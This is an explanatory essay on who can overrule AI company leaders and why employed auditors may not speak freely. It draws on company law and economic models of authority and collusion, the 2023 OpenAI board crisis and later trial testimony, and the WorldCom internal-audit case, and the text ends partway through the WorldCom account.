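# Who can overrule an AI company's leaders, and why auditors they employ may not speak freely

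## Who can appoint, dismiss and overrule whom in a company

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determine who runs a company and who can stop them. Usually, shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive hires and directs everyone else. Companies also hire people to check that work, such as auditors who test the accounts, engineers who certify a product and, in artificial intelligence, researchers who assess whether a model is safe to release. Frontier AI developers, also called AI labs, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence about danger at these companies comes first from the people who do such checks, and many of them work for the company they are assessing.

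### The legal chain

Company law varies by jurisdiction, but Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, is the usual reference point. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders do not manage the company, but holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any or all of the directors, with or without cause. Shareholders normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms, with only some seats up for election each year. Where shareholders can cast all their votes for one candidate, a large enough minority can keep its own director in place.

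Directors cannot remove each other. The Delaware Court of Chancery repeated that rule in 2010 when it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Shareholders cannot dismiss executives directly either. In 2015 the same court invalidated a bylaw that one company's shareholders had adopted so that they could dismiss officers over the board's objection. It held that the bylaw would "unduly interfere with directors' management prerogatives", as quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015). Shareholders who want a different chief executive therefore have to change the board first. This is easy for a controlling shareholder, meaning a person or body with enough votes to choose and remove the directors, but thousands of scattered shareholders would have to campaign for votes.

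The board can usually remove the chief executive at any time without giving a reason. The chief executive's contract may promise money in that event, but it does not guarantee the job. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of all directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the vote. On a board of six, four directors can therefore hold a meeting, and three of them can remove the chief executive.

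American employees below the chief executive are usually employed at will, which means the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The law forbids dismissal for discriminatory reasons and some forms of retaliation, which means harming someone because they raised a concern. But the employer need not give a reason, which makes a forbidden one hard to prove. At-will workers can also leave whenever they like, and this becomes important when many of them threaten to leave at once.

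On paper, the board can overrule the chief executive on anything, the chief executive can overrule the staff, and nobody has a legal right to overrule anyone above them.

### Formal and real authority

A board can have the right to decide but still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, an agent, such as a company's management, looks for projects and recommends one to a principal, such as its board. The principal chooses how much effort to put into studying the options itself. If it learns enough, it picks the project it prefers, whatever the agent recommended. Otherwise, it approves the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out far worse and the agent's preferred project also benefits the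 principal somewhat on average.

The executive's own choice goes through with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the chance that the board informs itself and e is the chance that the executive does. For example, if a board informs itself on one question in five and its chief executive does so on nine in ten, he will get his way 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), although the board could lawfully overrule him every time.

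Several things lower E. A board learns less about each matter when it has too many to consider or must decide in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A board also has less reason to investigate when it thinks the executive shares its aims. Delaware law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them.

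The executive may also prefer to keep the board uninformed. In the model, a subordinate who could make the board's inquiries easier compares how much of his private benefit he would keep if an informed board made the decision with how likely he is to get the whole benefit if only he is informed. When his aims are far from the board's, he does better by staying silent, so the board goes without his information when it needs it most.

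Applying this to auditing is complicated. In the model, scrutiny has a drawback, because an executive who expects the board to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole point out that this does not apply when both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, where closer checking improves behaviour. Accounting fraud fits that description well. A decision to release an AI model that may be dangerous fits it only in part, since people inside the company can honestly disagree about the risk.

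Workers can also have real authority because they can refuse orders, even if they have no private information. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1951 defined authority as a worker letting a boss choose the worker's actions within an "area of acceptance". The worker can refuse orders outside that area. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out quitting because every decision in it leaves both sides no worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting becomes relevant when the boss's preferred choice can badly hurt the worker.

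### Why a supervisor may side with the person she supervises

An owner who cannot watch the work can pay somebody else to watch it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asks when this fails; he published the formal model in 1986. He considers three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In his example, the supervisor is a production engineer who samples the worker's output, counts the faulty pieces and reports to the owner, who never sees the faults directly.

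If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can pay the engineer a flat wage, so that she gains nothing by lying, and tie the worker's pay to the number of faults she reports. But if the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner cannot see, a flat wage no longer keeps her honest. Each fault she reports costs the worker money, so the two of them can share the gain from each fault she leaves out, and even a small favour makes lying worthwhile for her. In the extreme case, her reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ her.

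The favours are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole lists a quiet workshop, mutual affection, and jobs that defence contractors give to the civil servants who dealt with them. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. The worker can also enforce a bargain more easily than the owner can, since he knows what the engineer saw and can tell whether she kept her side of it. Tirole therefore suggests moving supervisors around, bringing in outside auditors and consultants who will not stay long, and replacing discretion with rules. He warned that relying on independent checkers is not foolproof, because it leaves open the question of who checks them, as with police who check the police.

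The background paper for Tirole's Nobel Prize (2014) treats capture, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those she checks, as a case of the same collusion. It describes a later model by Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont in which a government agency sometimes learns that a regulated firm's costs are low, a fact the firm would like to hide. The agency can freely report that costs are high, because the firm is happy for everyone to know. A captured checker therefore keeps reporting but leaves out unwelcome facts, so an owner would see a steady flow of reassuring reports whether or not the checker had been captured. The authority above the agency can pay it to reveal that costs are low, but the payment has to exceed whatever the firm would offer for silence, and the firm will offer more when it has more to lose.

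The position inside a company is often worse than in Tirole's workshop, where the owner hires both the engineer and the worker. A company's auditor may have to report on an executive who sets her pay and can dismiss her, and who therefore doesn't need to offer her favours to influence her report.

### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

The standard way to keep a company's board better informed is internal audit, a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports to the board, not to the executives whose work it checks. The team usually reports to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and its auditors. Boards need this because, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they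 seem to want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to believe the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

The Three Lines Model sets out the roles of managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the model and published a new version on 8 July 2026 to replace the earlier paper (The IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises these roles. The first line is managers and operating staff, who run the business and own its risks. The second is specialist risk functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which makes no management decisions so that it never has to audit its own. At an AI lab, the team that trains a model would belong to the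 first line and, on most readings, the team that tests it for dangerous abilities would belong to the second. IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) places the first two lines inside the management structure and only internal audit outside it.

How independent internal auditors are from management depends on their reporting line, the chain of people who direct, assess, pay and can dismiss them. Auditors commonly split this line in two. The head of audit reports "functionally" to the board, which approves her plans and decides on her appointment and removal, and "administratively" to an executive, who handles matters such as budgets and expenses. The administrative line leaves management with a good deal of influence. The IIA's *Roles and Responsibilities of Governance* (2025) says an audit team needs strong support from senior management as well as the board to stay properly resourced and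 independent. Schuett also lists capture by senior management among the limits of internal audit.

"Independent" is in fact a loose word for a checker, because it can refer to any of four powers.

- Who appoints her. Whoever picks the checker can pick a mild one, and then never has to threaten anybody.
- Who pays her. A finance chief who controls the audit budget can halve the team, or the bonuses, without dismissing a single person over a finding.
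- Who can dismiss her. This is the power that the law of at-will employment leaves almost unrestricted.
- Who controls publication. If only the board may read a finding, everything depends on the board. If the checker may publish it, then regulators, customers and journalists can act on it as well.

A checker can be independent in some ways and not in others. For example, an AI lab might choose and pay a tenured professor to test a model. The lab cannot remove her from her university post, but her contract may let it decide whether anyone else reads the results. No executive can dismiss an internal auditor who reports directly to the board, but the company pays her salary and she does not publish her findings.

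### An invented example: when does an auditor report?

The pressures on a single auditor fit into one comparison. She reports what she has found if

p × B > q × L

where p is the chance that someone acts on the report, B is what that would be worth to her, q is the chance that she loses her job for it, and L is what the loss would cost her.

In this made-up example, an auditor at an AI lab finds that the company skipped safety tests it had promised to run. She reports to the finance chief, who wants the release to go ahead. She puts the chance that he or anyone above him acts at 0.4, and her chance of dismissal at 0.3. She would give up $250,000 of her own money to see the matter put right, so B is $250,000. Losing the job would cost her $200,000 in pay while she looks for another, plus $600,000 in unvested shares, which the company has promised her if she still works there on a later date.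 L is therefore $800,000. The left side comes to $100,000 (0.4 × $250,000) and the right side to $240,000 (0.3 × $800,000), so she keeps quiet.

| Situation | p | B | q | L | p × B | q × L | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the finance chief | 0.4 | $250,000 | 0.3 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 | No |
| Board reads her report; finance chief can still dismiss her | 0.7 | $250,000 | 0.3 | $800,000 | $175,000 | $240,000 | No |
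| Board reads her report; only the board can dismiss her | 0.7 | $250,000 | 0.1 | $800,000 | $175,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Anonymous report, fully believed | 0.4 | $250,000 | 0.1 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Anonymous report, half ignored | 0.25 | $250,000 | 0.1 | $800,000 | $62,500 | $80,000 | No |
| Legal remedy that recovers half her loss | 0.4 | $250,000 | 0.3 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | No |
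| Reward of $400,000 if the report succeeds | 0.4 | $650,000 | 0.3 | $800,000 | $260,000 | $240,000 | Yes |

If an internal auditor reports to the board, her findings are more likely to be acted on, because they reach people with the power to act. She is less likely to be dismissed for reporting them only if the power to dismiss her also moves to the board. A company can easily draw the new reporting line on its organisation chart while still letting the finance chief dismiss her.

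Anonymity affects q, but it may also lower p, because nobody can ask follow-up questions of an author they cannot find. In a small team, colleagues will often guess who wrote the report anyway.

A legal remedy reduces L by compensating her after a dismissal, and it also reduces q if the company fears a lawsuit. With the other terms fixed, this auditor would speak only if she expected to recover more than 58% of her loss. A reward adds to B, and here it would have to exceed $350,000, mainly because of her shares. Even if nobody granted the shares to buy her silence, they have the same effect on her as the favours in Tirole's workshop, because she keeps them by staying on good terms with the company.

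The comparison is crude. It weighs conscience against potential losses, but some people would report almost regardless of what they stood to lose. The Nobel Prize paper notes that personal values and the wish for others' esteem can alter incentives quite strongly. The comparison also treats p and q as unrelated, but a board that acts on the report by removing the finance chief removes the person most likely to retaliate. Most people also fear a large loss more than these sums allow, so silence is more likely than the table suggests.

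The inequality applies both to staff acting together and to a person acting alone. When most of a company's staff threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, q is tiny for each of them because the company cannot dismiss them all and go on operating. Their p is high for the same reason. The order falls outside Simon's area of acceptance for nearly all of them, so they can defeat a board that is legally in charge of them, because it has nobody left to carry out its orders. An auditor seldom has that kind of support, since few colleagues have seen what she has seen and many of them hold the same shares. An executive can dismiss her even if her findings are correct, and the company can replace her in a month or two.

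## OpenAI, November 2023: staff reverse a decision of the board

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost every employee then threatened to resign. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

### A board with no investors above it

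OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a company that could take investors' money and give staff a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled this company, whose main legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity (OpenAI, 2019). AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

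David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's nonprofit therefore had no shareholders who could vote out its directors, as an ordinary Delaware company does. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, but The Fletcher School notes that the company never got a seat on the nonprofit's board. Only the courts and the state attorneys general who supervise charities had authority over the directors.

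The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were not employees and held no equity in the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, that he had thought for at least a year about proposing Altman's removal, but that it was not feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

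### Five days

On 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) reconstructs the days that followed from court exhibits. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on 17 November and gave one reason: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee, and they looked forward to "a seamless transition".

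Over the weekend the staff learned slightly more from a company statement, quoted by Fortune (2023). The company ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with financial, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board.

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, roughly, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, which made the idea less surprising, but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Sutskever testified that the other directors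 were "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed this and denied setting up the call.

Murati, whom the board had made chief executive when it fired Altman, tried to rehire him. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board said in a statement that it stood by its decision to fire Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had by then sided with Altman, and he offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft.

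The staff letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported around 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Nobody has seriously disputed, however, that the great majority of employees signed.

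The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Mobile World Live reported that they also asked for the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as new independent directors. Murati signed first. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed, three days after the company announced it. That left three directors holding out.

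The directors gave way on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor became chairman, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an investigation that the new directors commissioned.

### Why the threat to leave was credible

A threat by staff to resign is usually weak, because each employee would lose pay and shares by leaving and would rather the others left instead.

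Microsoft's offer meant that employees who resigned would still be paid, would not have to look for work, and would keep the same colleagues and boss. The staff wrote that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Many of them could also have gone to other labs. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because "it's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had founded xAI.

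Press reports that autumn described a plan to let OpenAI's staff sell some of their shares to outside investors, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors were unlikely to pay that for a company whose leaders had gone, so staff who hoped to sell had good reason to want Altman back. But the plan also gave them a reason not to resign, because their shares would be worth very little if everyone left. On its own, the planned sale therefore made their threat to resign less believable.

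Each employee's view of what the others would do changed this. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million of shares (the figures are invented). If she expects her colleagues to stay, resigning costs her $2 million and she will not do it. If she expects nine in ten of them to leave, and thinks the shares would then keep 5% of their value, resigning costs her $100,000, which Microsoft could cover with a signing bonus. Each new signature made a mass departure look more likely, which made the next person's threat to leave more believable.

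Signing was also much easier than resigning, because nobody would have to leave if the board gave in. The board did give in, so nobody knows how many of the 747 people who signed would have moved to Microsoft.

This helps explain Toner's remark about the mission. Directors who would rather have an empty company than one run by Altman have little to fear from resignations. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. But this position made sense only if the work would stop when employees left. Microsoft's offer meant that the staff could continue much the same work under Altman, at a company where the nonprofit had no say. The board would have kept its legal authority over OpenAI but lost most of its influence over what Altman built next. Even by the directors' own standards, taking him back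 may have been the less bad outcome.

### What the directors knew, and who told them

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Musk v. OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and Brockman for allegedly betraying its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because Musk did not sue over that.

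The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom. McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Field lists other alleged lies or omissions, about OpenAI's safety processes and Altman's ownership of its startup fund. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had a low chance of informing itself, and the directors had come to believe that Altman was keeping it low.

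The relationship got worse that October. Toner had co-written a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, and she later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever, however, said in his evidence that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he supported removing her himself.

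Since the directors did not trust the chief executive, they turned to his deputies. At the request of one or more of the three independent directors, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to all three by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. According to Reuters, Sutskever told the trial that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time".

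Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that he had checked very little of this. One allegation was that Altman had said the model GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the company's internal safety board. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had not thought to speak to the colleagues the memo named as witnesses, and as far as he recalled, the directors never discussed doing so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He did not retract the allegations, though, and said he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

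Altman denied the charge of dishonesty. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the same events for the new board between December 2023 and March 2024. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement had stated its reasons accurately, and that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct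 "did not mandate removal".

We learn little from that last conclusion, because a board does not need any reason to dismiss a chief executive, let alone one that leaves it no choice. The finding about safety and the former directors' accounts can both be true if the directors never judged a particular product dangerous but stopped believing what Altman told them, including about safety. Outsiders cannot check either finding in any depth, because OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had their seats because of the settlement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had asked for Taylor by name. The only full inquiry therefore took place after Altman had won his dispute with the old board. This is not evidence that Taylor and Summers steered the result, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their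 independence.

### What staff knew when they signed

Most employees knew much less than the directors did. They had one sentence about candour and a weekend statement that seemed to rule out anything serious. They also seem not to have known that Murati, the first person to sign their letter, had supplied much of the case against Altman. The letter even criticised the board for replacing her as interim chief executive.

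Murati knew the board's reasons well. In texts that night, she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Murati had wanted the board to justify the decision better before she backed it, but Toner thought Murati didn't realize that her backing was what would have made it legitimate in the eyes of staff.

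Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", but also that she wanted him to stay (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She described her concerns as "completely management related", and an executive can complain about her boss without wanting the board to dismiss him overnight. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not come back (iFeng, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). She may well be right, but the staff still signed without information that she could have given them.

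The directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had confided in them, since almost any example would have pointed to its source. But they were asking 770 people to accept the loss of a popular boss on trust. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons either, and he called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

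### Did the staff correct a mistake?

On a favourable reading, the staff stopped an inexperienced board from wrecking the company over a decision it could not explain. WilmerHale's criticisms, Sutskever's admissions and his reason for signing all support this reading. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), he testified that he backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not come to believe that Altman was honest. Others may have signed for the same reason. The researcher Noam Brown wrote that Monday that "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned.

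The trouble with this reading is that the staff could see that the board had explained its decision badly, but not whether the decision was wrong. Yet they demanded that every director resign. If they had objected only to the lack of explanation, they could have demanded the evidence instead, or an independent inquiry before anyone permanently lost a job.

On the unfavourable reading, staff acted out of financial interest and loyalty when they overruled the only body that could restrain the chief executive. Joshua Achiam, a witness for OpenAI, confirmed at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in 2026, about ten times the valuation in the planned staff sale. A stake of that size might therefore have been worth very roughly $1 million in November 2023, which is still enough to influence most people.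 Sutskever, whose stake had grown to about $7 billion by the trial, testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity.

But money doesn't explain everything either. Anyone who really meant to follow Altman to Microsoft was ready to risk their shares, which mattered less to them than their colleagues, their work or Altman himself. If the staff were mainly protecting their shares, the threat to leave was partly a bluff. We can't tell from the letter which was true, because people with quite different motives signed it.

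There was also some pressure. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, and she was one of the directors they defeated. Altman's texts with Murati are firmer evidence of his involvement. Before the letter became public, he asked her whether it was time to send it to the board. Hundreds of employees were also posting hearts in his support or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so anyone who stayed silent was easy to notice. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis. Press reports after Altman's return quoted unnamed employees who had felt pressured to sign, but a few anonymous accounts cannot show how common this was.

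Around 65% of the staff had signed by the time the letter became public. Pressure probably played a larger part in the rise from there to 97%, when a missing name would have stood out, than in the first 500 signatures. Some early signatories may also have been pressed by phone, but it is hard to believe that Altman lacked majority support.

The evidence fits a mixture of these readings, and it suggests that "the staff reversed the board" is slightly misleading. Murati led the signatories, Altman had a say in the timing, and Nadella made it easy for staff to leave. Without the executives and the largest investor, the same 770 people would have had much less leverage. The directors had enough votes to fire Altman, but they had not secured a senior executive to defend the decision in public, and they were unwilling or unable to show anyone the evidence they had gathered.

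### The board after 2023

The settlement changed the board's membership more than its powers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal" for him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI later created a board safety committee and, in 2026, dismissed some of its safety researchers.

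In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. D'Angelo is the only director left of the four who dismissed Altman.

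The nonprofit could therefore still have him dismissed, but it would now have more to lose. When conventional shares replaced the old capped returns, the Foundation held 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the rest. A mass resignation would wipe out much of the money the Foundation plans to spend on charitable work, so its directors would find it harder to say that they would accept a company without staff.

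### "Pacing the Frontier": a petition the company supported

On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of them came from OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, above all the use of AI to build better AI. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

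The signatories were not defying their employers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI said in its own statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. According to Axios (2026), Altman said that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described what the signatories were asking for as something no lab wanted to do alone. A request to governments therefore made more sense than an ultimatum to a board.

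This makes the petition weak evidence of what staff can force a company to do. Nobody threatened to resign, and OpenAI had nothing to concede. The petition had 394 signatories, about half as many as in 2023, though the company was much larger. In both years the staff were pushing in a direction Altman publicly favoured, so their victory over the board in 2023 does not show that they could stop a release he was determined to make.

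The immediate results were company endorsements and a good deal of attention in Washington. That October, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" in this sense, and two other safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). When the three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, they did not link her dismissal to the petition. The automation that the petition addressed may matter more for staff power in the long run, because staff have less leverage in threatening to walk out if the company needs them less.

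## WorldCom, 2002: internal auditors who reported to the finance chief

OpenAI's staff defeated their board because nearly all of them acted together, but at WorldCom, an American telephone company, only a handful of internal auditors exposed a fraud. The finance chief who had directed it was also, for most purposes, their boss. By the time they exposed it in June 2002, the company's accounts had been false for about three years. American law then gave auditors and whistleblowers more protection, but many heads of internal audit still describe pressure to drop or soften their findings.

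### How WorldCom hid its costs

WorldCom grew through the 1990s by buying other companies with its own shares, which worked only while the share price kept rising. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, kept promising investors double-digit growth after the telecoms market turned down in 2000. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the result of an inquiry by three directors who joined the board after the scandal, identified more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and early 2002. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, directed the fraud, and the controller, David Myers, passed his instructions to the accountants.

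Most of the money came from line costs, the charges WorldCom paid to carry calls and data, which made up about half of its expenses. At first Sullivan's department made these costs look smaller by drawing on reserves set aside for future bills, but by the end of 2000 it had used up nearly all of them.

WorldCom then began to record line costs as investments. A company must deduct an operating cost from its profit straight away, but it can spread the cost of an investment, such as a new cable, over the years it expects to use that investment. In the second quarter of 2001, the accountants moved $560 million of line costs into the investment accounts. As a result, WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for that quarter instead of a loss of $401 million.

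Quite a few people in the finance and accounting departments knew or suspected that this was wrong. Some complained to their supervisors and a few refused to make particular entries, but nobody took the matter further. They believed they would lose their jobs if they openly opposed Sullivan, and WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. The investigators learned of only two employees who had complained to the human resources department about accounting. The company did nothing about either complaint, and both employees left soon afterwards.

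Apparently nobody raised the accounting with the internal auditors before April 2002. Some employees believed, or had read on the company's website, that the audit team reported directly to Sullivan, and one senior manager had never heard of the team.

### An audit team kept away from the accounts

Cynthia Cooper, the vice president in charge of internal audit, ran a small department, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecoms companies. Until 2002 her auditors mostly checked how well operations ran and left the accounts to Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor.

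The audit committee saw Cooper's list of planned audits each year, but it did little to set her priorities or follow up on problems she found. It met for a total of three to five hours a year. It had one important power on paper, which was that management needed its agreement to appoint or dismiss the head of internal audit.

Sullivan and Myers could control what Cooper saw, so they did not need to dismiss her. When she asked for a revenue report in 1999, Sullivan told a colleague, "Do not give her the total picture". In July 2001 Myers learned that Cooper's team had started reviewing line costs. He told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep the auditors out of the area that showed head office's adjustments, and the employee did so.

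### May and June 2002

By early 2002 Cooper's team had begun to look at financial questions. It concluded that the wireless business had set aside far too little money to cover customers who would not pay. Sullivan screamed at Cooper over this and told her she might know how to run an audit but did not know how to run a business. Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported her in her conflicts with Sullivan.

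In late May, Cooper brought forward a planned audit of capital spending. On 29 May a finance employee told the auditors that "prepaid capacity" explained part of the gap between two sets of figures. They had apparently never heard the term, although it covered about $800 million a quarter. The employee said he did not understand the entries and referred the auditors to Myers. A few days later, Myers emailed Cooper to ask why she was bothering with capital spending when the company was spending so little.

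On 11 June, Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" first, according to Fox News. He was planning a large write-down for the second quarter, which would have taken the inflated assets off the books. If Cooper had agreed, she would probably have found what looked like an ordinary restructuring loss instead of the false investments.

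She carried on, and Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got access to the computerised journal entries. He found the first false one quickly because the sums were so large and round.

Cooper and her colleague Glyn Smith contacted Bobbitt on or about 12 June, according to WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act*, which the company gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) at the end of that month. Bobbitt asked her to bring in Farrell Malone, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, which had replaced Andersen four weeks earlier. Both men encouraged her to continue but wanted more evidence before they went to the full committee.

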